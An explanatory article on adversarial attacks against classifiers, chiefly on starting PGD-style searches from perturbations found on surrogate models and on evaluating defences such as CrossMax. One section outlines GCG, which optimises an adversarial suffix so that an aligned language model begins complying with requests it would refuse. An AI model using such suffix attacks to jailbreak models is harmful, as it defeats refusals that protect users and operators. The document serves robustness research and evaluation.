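# Starting adversarial attacks from perturbations found on surrogate models

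## Adversarial perturbations, surrogate models and starting points

An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from one a machine-learning model handles correctly, yet makes the model fail. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed every pixel value of a photograph by an amount too small to see, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014). The change made GoogLeNet, an image classifier, label the photograph "gibbon" instead of "panda", according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review that reprints the picture.

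An adversarial attack searches for a change to a model's input, called a perturbation, that fools the model. The target model is the model the attacker wants to fool, together with any defence it carries. If the target is hard to search directly, the attacker may first attack a surrogate model, which is a different model or a simplified copy of the target that is easier to attack or access. The attacker then starts the search on the target from the perturbation that fooled the surrogate. This is called a warm start. A cold start begins from the unmodified input, a random point or a fixed default string.

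Goodfellow and colleagues offer a simple account of why such small changes can have large effects. Suppose part of a model computes a weighted sum of n input values, and the attacker moves each value by ε in whichever direction raises the sum. The sum rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight, so the effect grows with the number of values even though each moves by only ε. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with ε at 8/255 the sum rises by about 96m.

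### Searching inside the ε-ball

Without a limit on the perturbation, an attacker could swap the panda for a picture of a gibbon. The usual limit uses the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a perturbation by its largest change to any single value. The perturbation budget ε caps that change, and the inputs within the cap form the ε-ball around the original image x. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of defended classifiers, uses ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32 × 32 images, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. A budget of 8/255 lets each red, green and blue value change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. These budgets are meant to keep the true label the same everywhere in the ball, so that any change in the model's answer is a mistake.

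The attack is then an optimisation problem. Let L(x′, y) be a loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label y. The attacker looks for the permitted input with the highest loss:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x', y)$$

The standard tool for this is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack models and to train them. It repeats one update:

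$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x,\varepsilon)}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value raises the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same step α. This is the direction of steepest ascent under the ℓ∞ norm. The projection Π then returns the image to the ε-ball B(x, ε) by clipping any value that has moved more than ε from its original. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 8 and seven steps of size 2, on the 0–255 scale, so four steps in a constant direction move a pixel value from the centre of the ball to its edge. The projection cancels any further steps in that direction. The panda image came from the fast gradient sign method, a predecessor of PGD that takes a single step of size ε from x.

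The update determines every point in the search except the first, x₀. Mądry and colleagues drew x₀ at random from the ball, while other attacks set x₀ = x. A warm start sets x₀ = x + δₛ, where δₛ is the perturbation found on the surrogate. The starting point can matter because the loss has many local maxima, and runs from different starting points can stop at different ones.

With a warm start, the ε-ball stays centred on the original image. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) therefore passes that image to the search along with the starting point, x₀. The limit applies to the distance from the original image, and the surrogate's perturbation already uses some of that distance. If the attacker centred a new ball on x₀, the final perturbation could be as large as 2ε.

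### Goals, access and scores

The problem above describes an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a particular wrong label t and minimises L(x′, t), so the step in the update changes sign. Targeted attacks are harder. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) observe in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that, to make the stronger claim, papers that propose attacks tend to report targeted attacks and papers that propose defences tend to report untargeted ones, since a model that resists every untargeted attack also resists every targeted one.

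PGD needs the gradient of the target's loss. An attacker with full ("white-box") access knows the architecture and parameters and can compute the gradient by backpropagation. An attacker with query-only ("black-box") access can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be scores for every class or just the winning label. With scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly and measuring how the loss changes. The most direct method moves one value at a time up and down, which takes two queries per value. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of values in an ImageNet input at about 270,000, so one gradient would take about 540,000 queries. Other estimators use fewer queries by changing the whole image along a modest number of random directions, weighting each direction by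 the resulting change in loss, and averaging. These estimates are noisier, and an attack still needs many of them. Queries take time, may cost money and expose the attacker to detection, so the number of queries is the main measure of efficiency in this setting.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Ideally it would count only the inputs that no permitted perturbation can make the model misclassify, but Croce and colleagues point out that computing this exactly is intractable in general. Researchers instead measure accuracy under one particular attack, which gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. If the attack's search stops too early or gets stuck, the model looks more robust than it is. When a better starting point lowers the measured robust accuracy of the same model, the earlier estimate was too high.

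Attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs on which the attack achieves its goal. Attack success rate and robust accuracy need not add up to 100%. If a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, and an attacker who tries only those 90 fools it on 45, the attack success rate is 50% and the robust accuracy is 45%. The denominator varies between papers. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, attack all the test images, including those the model already misclassified, because the defence they study is random and its output for the same image can change from one run to the next.

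### Adversarial training and masked gradients

The most durable empirical defence is adversarial training. At each training step, PGD perturbs the images in the current batch, and the model then learns to give the perturbed images their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write this as a problem with two levels, in which the attack solves the inner one and training solves the outer one:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

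Here θ stands for the model's parameters. The result is an adversarially trained model, or robust model for short, though "robust" is a matter of degree. Zhang and colleagues say that all other empirical defences, meaning those supported by tests but not by a mathematical guarantee, have eventually been broken.

Many of those defences appeared strong because of gradient masking. Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, use the term for models that lack useful gradients. Their example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar stored example. A tiny change to the image usually does not change the label, so there is no slope to follow. Adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can often find them on a smoothed version of the classifier. Zhang and colleagues define masking as the local gradient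 failing to line up usefully with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples, which can happen even when a gradient exists. This sense matters most for warm starts, because the adversarial examples are inside the ball but a search that follows the gradient from x does not reach them.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, trace the problem to several mechanisms. A defence may include an operation that is numerically unstable or has no derivative, such as rounding. It may run the input through a chain of computations so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. It may also be random, so that each gradient reflects only one draw of the randomness. They also list symptoms, and the most telling one here is a query-only attack that succeeds more often than a full-access one. An attacker with full access can also run any query-only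 attack, so if using the gradient makes the attack worse, the fault lies in the gradient.

Randomness has a standard remedy, expectation over transformation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, devised it for physical objects: they wanted a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier would label a rifle from many angles, so they optimised the average result over random viewpoints, with a fresh sample at each step. Against a random defence the attacker averages over the defence's own random choices r in the same way:

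$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r[L_r(x, y)] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L_{r_i}(x, y)$$

Each PGD step now requires n gradient computations instead of one. Averaging removes noise from the gradient, but it does not help when the averaged loss is itself flat or misleading. In that case, the attacker has to change the loss, the search method or the starting point.

### Searching over text

PGD does not carry over directly to language models, because text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), which cannot be shifted by a small amount such as 8/255. The usual gradient attack on language models is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The attacker appends an adversarial suffix to a request that the model would normally refuse, and optimises the suffix to make the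 model likely to open its reply with a phrase of agreement that repeats the request. The loss is the negative log-probability of that opening, so here the attacker minimises the loss. At each step GCG computes the gradient with respect to the choice of token at every position in the suffix and uses it to shortlist replacements, 256 per position in the original experiments. With 20 positions, that makes 5,120 possible single swaps. GCG draws 512 at random, runs the model on each to obtain its exact loss, and keeps the best. It needs the exact losses because the gradient gives a straight-line estimate, which is unreliable over a change as large as a whole token. The suffix's length, rather than an ε-ball, limits the attack. The customary starting point is a row of exclamation marks, which is a cold start because it is a fixed default string. A warm start replaces it with a suffix that already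 works on another model.

### Three uses of a surrogate

A surrogate may be a public model for the same task, a substitute that the attacker trains on the target's outputs, as Papernot and colleagues did, or a copy of the target without one component of its defence. Using such a copy requires full access to the target and makes sense when the missing component masks the gradient. With any of these surrogates, the attacker can compute as many useful gradients as the search requires. Attackers then use the resulting perturbation in different ways, and the literature often calls quite different procedures "transfer".

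In a pure transfer attack, the attacker finds a perturbation on the surrogate and applies it to the target. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines transferability as the ability of an example that fools the surrogate to fool the target too. The attack uses one query per attempt and needs no gradient from the target, but it includes no step to correct a perturbation that falls just short on the target.

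Another approach searches on the target itself and consults the surrogate's gradient along the way. Cheng and colleagues do this with query-only access. Their estimator nudges the image along random directions, as described above, but tilts each direction uᵢ towards the surrogate's gradient v:

$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\, v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\, \xi_i$$

Here v has length one, and ξᵢ is a random direction of length one at right angles to it. The attack uses extra queries to estimate how well v agrees with the target's gradient, and sets the weight λ accordingly. At λ = 1 it uses only the surrogate's gradient, and at λ = 0 it searches only in directions perpendicular to that gradient. When the attacker has full access to the target, the counterpart is a technique from Athalye and colleagues for defences that have no usable derivative. It runs the real defence to obtain its output and substitutes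 a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. In both methods the surrogate influences every step at which the attacker uses it.

A warm start uses the surrogate once, before the search on the target begins. The attacker runs PGD or GCG on the surrogate, takes the resulting perturbation or suffix as the starting point x₀, and then follows the target's loss through exact gradients or queries. Suya and colleagues reason that models for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between classes, so a perturbation that fails to transfer may still be closer than the original image to the region the attacker wants to reach.

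A surrogate can be good for one of these purposes and poor for another. Suya and colleagues considered both gradients and starting points from surrogates, but kept only the starting points after finding that the gradients of their local and target models were almost orthogonal. Cheng and colleagues, however, used surrogate gradients successfully in untargeted attacks. One plausible reason that starting points can help when gradients don't is that a gradient describes the slope at a single point, where two models can disagree from one pixel to the next, while a finished perturbation is the sum of many steps and reflects the shape of a wider region.

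A single attack can also use a surrogate's perturbation both as a transfer attack and as a starting point. Suya and colleagues first submit the perturbation to the target unchanged and begin a search only if it fails. A success on that first query is a transfer, so only the searches that follow show how useful the perturbation is as a starting point.

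## What the starting point changes in a gradient attack

An attacker with full access to the target runs a warm-started attack in four steps:

1. Run PGD on the surrogate's loss, starting from the original image x, and keep the resulting perturbation δₛ.
2. Project x + δₛ into the ε-ball around x, and clip any pixel value that falls below 0 or above 255.
3. Submit the projected image to the target. If the target misclassifies it, stop and count the result as a transfer.
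4. Otherwise run PGD on the target's loss from the projected image, projecting back into the same ball after every step, until the target misclassifies the image or the steps run out.

With query-only access, the attacker estimates the gradients in step 4 from queries and keeps the other steps the same. The projection in step 2 has no effect if the surrogate attack's result is already within the budget and has valid pixel values, but it matters if the attacker gave the surrogate attack a larger budget.

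The starting point determines which part of the ball of permitted images the attack explores and how many steps it needs. PGD uses only the slope of the loss at the current point, so with small steps it climbs towards whichever local maximum lies uphill from where it began. A warm start doesn't change the ball or the target's loss, so a cold start could in principle find any adversarial example that a warm start finds.

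### Step size, momentum and stopping rules

Small steps keep more of the starting perturbation, including its mistakes. With ε = 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a pixel value needs eight steps to cross from one edge of the ball to the other. PGD on the surrogate tends to leave many values at an edge, because four steps in a constant direction from the clean image reach it. If the surrogate's gradient pushed a value to the wrong edge, the target's gradient has to point the other way for eight steps in a row to move it to the correct one. A seven-step attack, the length that Mądry and colleagues used in training on CIFAR-10, would leave that value 2/255 short of the correct edge.

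Large steps can erase the warm start. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced Auto-PGD (APGD), the most widely used refinement of PGD, which doesn't require the user to choose a step size. Its first step has size 2ε (16/255 here), the full width of the ball, so it moves a pixel value from anywhere in the ball to the edge selected by the sign of the gradient. After that step, the image depends on the warm start only through those signs, except at values where the gradient is zero.

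At fixed checkpoints, APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. In a run of 100 steps, the first three checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41 and 57, so the step size cannot shrink to 2/255 before step 57. Each time APGD halves the step size, it also returns to the highest-loss point it has found so far. That point may be the warm start itself, in which case APGD searches from it again with a smaller step. An attacker who has reason to trust the start can use a small step from the beginning instead.

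Erasing the starting point's influence is useful when the local gradient is misleading. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 defended classifiers, and with cross-entropy loss APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of them. Where APGD lost, the best PGD version was usually one that took steps of 2ε throughout, and the defences masked their gradients. Steps that large jump between edges of the allowed region, so they test widely separated points instead of following a misleading gradient. Other attacks also begin with large steps and shrink them later. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019), for example, cuts the step size tenfold halfway through the run and again at three quarters.

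Momentum adds part of the previous move to the current one. In APGD, each move after the first is 75% of the new step plus 25% of the previous move. A warm start supplies a position but no previous move on the target, so the first step relies on the target's gradient alone. An implementation could carry over the last move from the surrogate, but this would help little where the target's loss is flat, because a previous move of one unit would add only a third of a unit in total (a quarter, then a sixteenth, and so on).

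The stopping rule matters on both the surrogate and the target. An attacker who stops the surrogate attack at its first success gets a perturbation just past the surrogate's class boundary. Running it longer moves the perturbation further in a direction that raises the surrogate's loss, which helps if that direction also raises the target's loss and otherwise adds steps to the attack. On the target, an attack that always runs to the end and returns the last image can move away from an adversarial example it has already found. Stopping at the first success prevents this, and returning the highest-loss image, as APGD does, usually does too. Stopping when the loss has not improved for several steps saves computation, but it also ends runs in which the loss would have risen higher after a temporary drop.

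### A search along one pixel value

An example with a single pixel value shows how starts that look alike can lead to different results. Let δ be the change to that value in units of 1/255, so the ball runs from −8 to 8. The search moves one unit per step in the direction of higher loss, and it succeeds when the loss reaches 1. The target's loss is

$$L(\delta)=\begin{cases}\tfrac{2}{15}(\delta+8) & -8\le\delta<-5\\[2pt] \tfrac{1}{5}(-\delta-3) & -5\le\delta<-3\\[2pt] 0 & -3\le\delta\le 3\\[2pt] \tfrac{1}{5}(\delta-3) & 3<\delta\le 8\end{cases}$$

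The loss is flat around the original image. It rises steadily to the right and reaches 1 at the edge of the ball. On the left, it rises to a local maximum of 0.4 at −5 and falls back to 0 at −8.

| Start | Loss at start | Path | Highest loss reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original image) | 0 | does not move | 0 |
| 2 (from a surrogate) | 0 | does not move | 0 |
| 4 (from a surrogate) | 0.2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1 (success) |
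| −8 (from a surrogate) | 0 | −7, −6, −5, then back and forth | 0.4 |

A cold start at 0 gives the search no slope to follow. The surrogate perturbation of 4 does not transfer, since its loss on the target is only 0.2, but it lies on the right slope, and the search from there succeeds in four steps. A surrogate perturbation of 2 is in the right direction but still leaves the search on the flat part. A perturbation of −8 uses the whole budget and may fool the surrogate with high confidence, but the search from there climbs to the false peak and stays there.

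All three surrogate results fail a transfer test, so the test cannot distinguish them. The target's loss at the start is a better guide, but it can also mislead. An attacker who ranked candidate starts by this loss would try −5 first, because its loss of 0.4 is twice that of the start at 4, even though −5 is already at the top of the wrong hill.

The step size changes these outcomes. The slope at −8 points right, so a single step of 16 lands on 8 and succeeds where steps of 1 failed. Large steps can also make the search fail. Suppose that the loss reached 1 at 6 and fell back to 0 at 8. Steps of 1 from the start at 4 would succeed after two moves. A step of 16 would overshoot to 8, where the slope points left, and the search would then keep moving between the edges at −8 and 8. A search that stored the start at 4 as its best point could return to it and reach the peak once the step had shrunk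 to 2.

### Random restarts

Attackers usually deal with bad starts by running the attack several times, each from a new random point in the ball, and counting it as successful if any run succeeds. In the one-pixel example, a start drawn uniformly between −8 and 8 succeeds if it lands between 3 and 8, which has probability 5/16, or about 31%. Three independent runs all fail with probability (11/16)³, so at least one succeeds about 67% of the time.

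Tramèr and colleagues, criticising an evaluation that used no restarts, remark that restarting an attack can often reduce accuracy by 10% or more. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares image models with two kinds of attention layer and finds that PGD succeeds more often with three random starts per input. Single runs had therefore understated how vulnerable these models were, though the models' ranking stayed the same.

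A random start is much less likely to succeed when many values must all start well. Suppose an attack succeeds only if ten pixel values, each with the loss curve above, all start on their good slopes. A random start then succeeds with probability (5/16)¹⁰, or about 1 in 113,000, and the attacker would need about 127,000 runs to bring the chance of at least one success back to 67%. If a surrogate placed each value on the right slope with probability 0.9, independently of the others, a single warm start would get all ten right about 35% of the time. In this setting, a surrogate that often places each value on the right slope helps more than any practical number of random restarts.

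If the attacks on the surrogate and the target are both deterministic, however, a warm start that fails once will fail again, because rerunning the attacks produces the same starting point. A random restart draws a new starting point each time. To try a different warm start, the attacker needs to use another surrogate or vary the attack on the first.

### What the example leaves out

Pixel values in a real classifier are not independent, because changing one alters the slopes for the others. Many combinations of changes can also cause a mistake, and one gradient computation gives a direction for all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The figure of 1 in 113,000 therefore shows how quickly the odds shrink as independent requirements are added, but it is a poor guide to how often PGD fails in practice.

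The flat stretch is also flatter than most real ones. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a value stays where it is only if its gradient is exactly zero. Exact zeros occur because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as the model's confidence in the correct class approaches 100%, and a computer eventually rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model for which the gradient vanished at almost every pixel value. Dividing the model's class scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made the attack much more effective. An attacker with this problem can rescale the scores or change the loss instead of looking for a better starting point.

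Some defences create many small plateaus in the loss instead of one large one. For example, k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a small change to the input can switch the set of active units. Tramèr and colleagues plotted its loss near an unmodified image and found that it stayed roughly constant, jumped, then stayed constant again, all within a change of 0.1% of the input. A warm start on such a surface would probably land on another plateau. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged gradients over 20,000 random perturbations at each step to estimate the slope on a larger scale. This cut accuracy from the claimed 13.1% to 0% on the standard version and from the claimed 50.0% to 0.16% on the adversarially trained one. A warm start helps most when the loss has a usable slope somewhere in the ball but the search would otherwise begin where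 it cannot follow that slope.

The example also assumes a particular result from the surrogate. In practice, that result depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target, and searches on real models do stall after starting from a perturbation found on a poor surrogate.

### Starts that differ in the model's output

Random starts are also weak in high dimensions because they all have much the same effect on the model. If every weight in Goodfellow and colleagues' sum of 3,072 pixel values has size m, a perturbation that moves every value in the direction that increases the sum raises it by about 96m. A uniformly random perturbation moves some values in that direction and others in the opposite one, so most of the effect cancels. With n pixel values, each changed by at most ε, the sum typically changes by εm√(n/3), or about m here.

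In *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (2020), Tashiro, Song and Ermon proposed output-diversified initialisation to get around this. For each restart, the attacker draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class, which gives a vector w. With f(x) as the model's vector of class scores, the attacker moves the image so as to raise the weighted sum of those scores:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{B(x,\varepsilon)}\big(x_k + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\, w^\top f(x_k))\big)$$

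Two such steps, each requiring about as much computation as a PGD step, produce the starting point, and ordinary PGD runs from there. The method makes its random draw in the output space, and the gradient converts that draw into a coordinated change to the pixels.

On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the average distance between the model's outputs at two starting points rose from 0.38 with uniform random starts to 6.41 with the new starts. Two steps of ordinary PGD from random points gave only 0.43, so the extra gradient steps alone do not explain the difference. With 20 restarts and the same total number of steps, the new starts lowered measured robust accuracy from 46.06% to 44.45% on CIFAR-10 and from 43.5% to 42.3% on an ImageNet model. On MNIST, the drop was only 0.1 points.

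The reduction in computation was larger. A tuned version brought the CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy down to 44.00% with 3,000 gradient steps per image. The strongest earlier attack, which targeted each wrong class in turn, needed 180,000 steps to reach 44.03%. This suggests that when the gradients are informative, diversified starts mainly reduce the number of steps an attack needs and do little to lower the robust accuracy it finds.

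*Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) explains that the initial gradient direction can commit PGD to one wrong class while the nearest adversarial example belongs to another. A random output direction may favour that other class, but a single draw does not guarantee this, so the method's benefit appears only over several restarts. According to Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, a later attack called Adaptive AutoAttack instead chooses output directions using earlier perturbations that caused misclassifications.

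A surrogate can also provide output diversity. Tashiro and colleagues computed diversified perturbations on one ImageNet classifier and measured their effect on another. The average distance between outputs was 0.79, compared with 0.07 for random noise. The advantage disappeared when they used untrained networks as surrogates. So the surrogate must have learned some of what the target has learned, even when it is used only to spread out the starting points.

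### Starts from a trained generator

An attacker with many images to perturb can train a network to produce the starting perturbations. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) does this for attacks on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. The attacker wants the model to describe one image as if it were another. Existing attacks optimise a perturbation on several surrogate image encoders and then submit the finished image to the target. The paper's generator, SPARK, takes both images and refines a random perturbation through four passes of the same network. The existing attack then continues from that perturbation.

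Fifty gradient steps from SPARK's starting points gave an attack success rate of 63.4%, compared with 61.6% for 300 steps from random starts. When both used 300 steps, SPARK's starting points raised the success rates of three attacks by 7.4, 11.4 and 15.3 percentage points over random starts, averaged over six target models. The generator's perturbations had a success rate of 54.9% with no further search.

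All the gradients in these experiments came from the surrogates, so the better start improved the search on the surrogates, and the resulting perturbations then transferred to the target. This is evidence that starting points matter in a long optimisation, but the experiments did not test a search on the target. The saving per image also excludes the computation used to train the generator on 50,400 image pairs, so the method saves computation overall only across a large number of attacks.

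### Starting on a different loss

An attack can also start from a perturbation found on the target itself with a different loss. Antoniou and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps and changed the loss partway through. They describe this as a more complicated form of initialisation, since each stage starts from the perturbation built up in earlier stages. Their losses included cross-entropy and the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), which Croce and Hein introduced with APGD. DLR divides the gap between the correct class's score and the best other score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant therefore leaves the loss unchanged, which removes the vanishing gradients that affect cross-entropy.

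The tests covered 25 adversarially robust models and always started from the unmodified image to remove randomness. Switching from cross-entropy to DLR halfway gave lower robust accuracy on every model than either loss alone. Compared with the better of the two losses, the average drop was 1.39 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 1.19 on CIFAR-100 and 2.29 on ImageNet. Switching from the margin loss (the plain gap between scores) to DLR made almost no difference. Those two losses are so similar that a search stuck at a local maximum of one is likely to be stuck on the other. By the same reasoning, a surrogate that shares the target's local maxima would be a poor source of starting points.

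The order of the losses affects the strength of the attack. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, ESANN, April 2026) presents a version of APGD that uses cross-entropy in the initialisation phase and DLR afterwards. This version left a robust CIFAR-10 model with a robust accuracy of 67.67%, compared with 68.23% for DLR throughout, 70.28% for cross-entropy throughout, and 69.55% for the two losses in reverse order. A targeted version of APGD, which tries several wrong classes, reached 67.29% but took seven times as long.

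The initialisation phase in APGD computes the gradient for the first step, so changing the loss there seems to affect very little of the run. It could still matter because the first step is large enough to move every pixel value to an edge of the ball, and the initial gradient decides which edge. Most of the improvement over using cross-entropy throughout comes from using DLR for the remaining steps, but the small gain over using DLR throughout comes from using cross-entropy for the initial gradient.

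### Starting with a larger budget

The attacker can also make the first problem easier by relaxing the limit on the perturbation. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) introduced this method for attacks that limit the total size of the pixel changes (the ℓ₁ norm) instead of the largest single change. The attack runs 30% of its steps in a ball of radius 3ε, 30% at 2ε and the last 40% at ε. Between phases, it projects the current image into the next, smaller ball and continues from there. The best points under an ℓ₁ limit tend to lie on low-dimensional faces of the permitted region, which a search confined to that region may take many steps to reach. In a larger ball, these points lie in the interior, so the search can approach them from any side.

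The projection has to be exact for this to work well. Under the ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can get the nearest permitted image by clipping each value to the ball and then to the valid pixel range. Under the ℓ₁ limit, applying the two projections in turn can leave part of the budget unused and make some permitted images unreachable. Croce and Hein therefore project onto both constraints together. In their tests on two CIFAR-10 models, the image found using the larger balls already had a high loss, and a few more steps were enough to beat the other attacks.

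The one-pixel example shows how a larger budget can improve a random start. Suppose the ball runs from −16 to 16, and the loss keeps rising to the right of 8 and stays at 0 to the left of −8. A random start now succeeds if it lands between 3 and 16, because projection brings any value above 8 back to 8, where the loss is 1. The probability of success rises from 5/16 to 13/32, or about 41%. A start at 0 gains nothing because the loss is still flat there.

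In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) applied the idea under the ℓ∞ limit to models that label every pixel of an image. An attack on such a model has to change the decision for 100,000 pixels or more at once, and the search sometimes got stuck whichever loss they used. Larger budgets drove accuracy to zero, so they concluded that the gradients were informative and the problem was the search. They used radii of 2ε, 1.5ε and ε, with the same split of the steps. With 300 steps in total, accuracy was lower in almost every case than with 300 steps at the final radius or three random restarts of 100 steps each. The gains were largest at a budget of 12/255.

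*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) uses a version of APGD that searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the model. The attack shrinks the radius for an image after each success and expands it after each failure, so a single run replaces separate attacks at a series of fixed radii.

One test on image classifiers found little benefit from a larger initial budget. Zhang and colleagues attacked a random defence by running APGD on a copy of it without CrossMax, the component that masked its gradients, and transferring the perturbations to the full defence. When they added radii of 3ε, 2ε and ε, measured robust accuracy fell from 16.4% to 15.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.8% to 16.0% on CIFAR-100. Repeated runs of the same attack varied by one to three points, so these drops could be due to chance.

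## Starting from a copy of the defence without the part that hides its gradients

When one component of a defence masks the gradient, an evaluator with full access can delete or replace that component in a copy of the target and keep everything else, including the trained parameters. Suppose the target combines the outputs z₁(x), …, zₙ(x) of several internal classifiers using a rule A. The copy F̃ feeds the same outputs into a smoother rule Ã:

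$$F(x)=A\big(z_1(x),\dots,z_n(x)\big),\qquad \tilde F(x)=\tilde A\big(z_1(x),\dots,z_n(x)\big)$$

The evaluator runs PGD on the loss of F̃ and submits the resulting image to F. If the component that hides the gradients comes before the classifier, as an image-cleaning filter does, the evaluator can leave it out of the copy.

The standard form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), Athalye and colleagues' smooth-approximation technique, still runs the component that hides the gradients at every step. An attack on a simplified copy never runs that component, so the evaluator learns whether it undoes the perturbation only after submitting the image to the full defence.

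### The Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence

The best-documented case involves a defence that Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed in *Ensemble everything everywhere* as an alternative to adversarial training. The defence makes four versions of each 32 × 32 image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, and enlarges them all to the same size. It adds random noise to each version, shifts it randomly by up to three pixels, and makes small random changes to its contrast and colour. The classifier takes all four versions at once, as an image with twelve colour channels instead of three.

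The defence also uses the classifier's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a small linear classifier on the output of each layer, so that every layer makes its own prediction. They had found that an attack on the final prediction barely changes the predictions of most earlier layers. For example, when an attack makes the network label an image of a dog "car", a layer halfway through still predicts "dog". Attacks on early layers mostly didn't change the predictions of middle and late layers. Fooling many layers at once should therefore be harder.

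Averaging the layers' class scores would waste this advantage, because an attacker could push one layer's score for the wrong class high enough to outweigh the rest. Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined the layers with a rule called CrossMax, which they modelled on auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid. It takes three steps:

1. In each layer, subtract the highest class score from all the scores, so that the layer's favourite class gets 0.
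2. For each class, subtract the highest value that any layer now gives it.
3. For each class, take the median across layers, or the k-th highest value, as the final score.

A combination of three such models, with no adversarial training, kept 71.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, the suite of attacks behind the RobustBench rankings. On CIFAR-100 it kept 48.2%, while the best model in those rankings at the time kept 42.7%. The perturbations tended to look like the attacker's target class, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan took as a sign that the model relied on the same features people do.

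### CrossMax on three layers and three classes

In this example, an attacker has already altered a photograph of a cat enough for the late layer to score "dog" above "cat". The table gives invented scores for three layers. Each cell shows the original score, followed by its values after steps 1 and 2.

| Layer | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3 → 0 → 0 | 2 → −1 → −1 | 0 → −3 → 0 |
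| Middle | 6 → 0 → 0 | 3 → −3 → −3 | 1 → −5 → −2 |
| Late | 4 → −5 → −5 | 9 → 0 → 0 | 2 → −7 → −4 |
| **Median after step 2** | **0** | **−1** | **−2** |
| Mean of the original scores | 4.33 | 4.67 | 1 |

The mean picks "dog" because the late layer's 9 outweighs the other two layers. CrossMax picks "cat".

The attacker now wants to raise dog's final score above cat's. A small change cannot move cat's final score, because cat has the highest score in two layers, and subtracting a layer's highest score from itself always gives 0. Dog's final score comes from the early layer and equals that layer's dog score minus its cat score, 2 − 3 = −1. The gap between the two final scores therefore depends on two of the nine original scores. Under the mean, it depends on six, because each layer's dog and cat scores have a weight of one third.

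The imbalance grows with the size of the model. A network with 54 layers and 100 classes has 5,400 layer scores, but the final CrossMax score for a class depends on at most four of them: the selected score, the highest score in the same layer, the score that set the maximum in step 2, and the highest score in that layer. The gradient still reaches the pixels, but it carries information from only a few layers at a time.

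The layers that supply the medians change during the attack. If the attacker raises the middle layer's dog score from 3 to 5 and leaves the other scores alone, the final scores for cat and dog stay the same. Above 5, the middle layer supplies dog's median, and the gradient for the gap between the two final scores switches from the early layer to the middle one. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this effect. The random noise makes the attack harder still, because two runs on the same image can put the layers in a different order.

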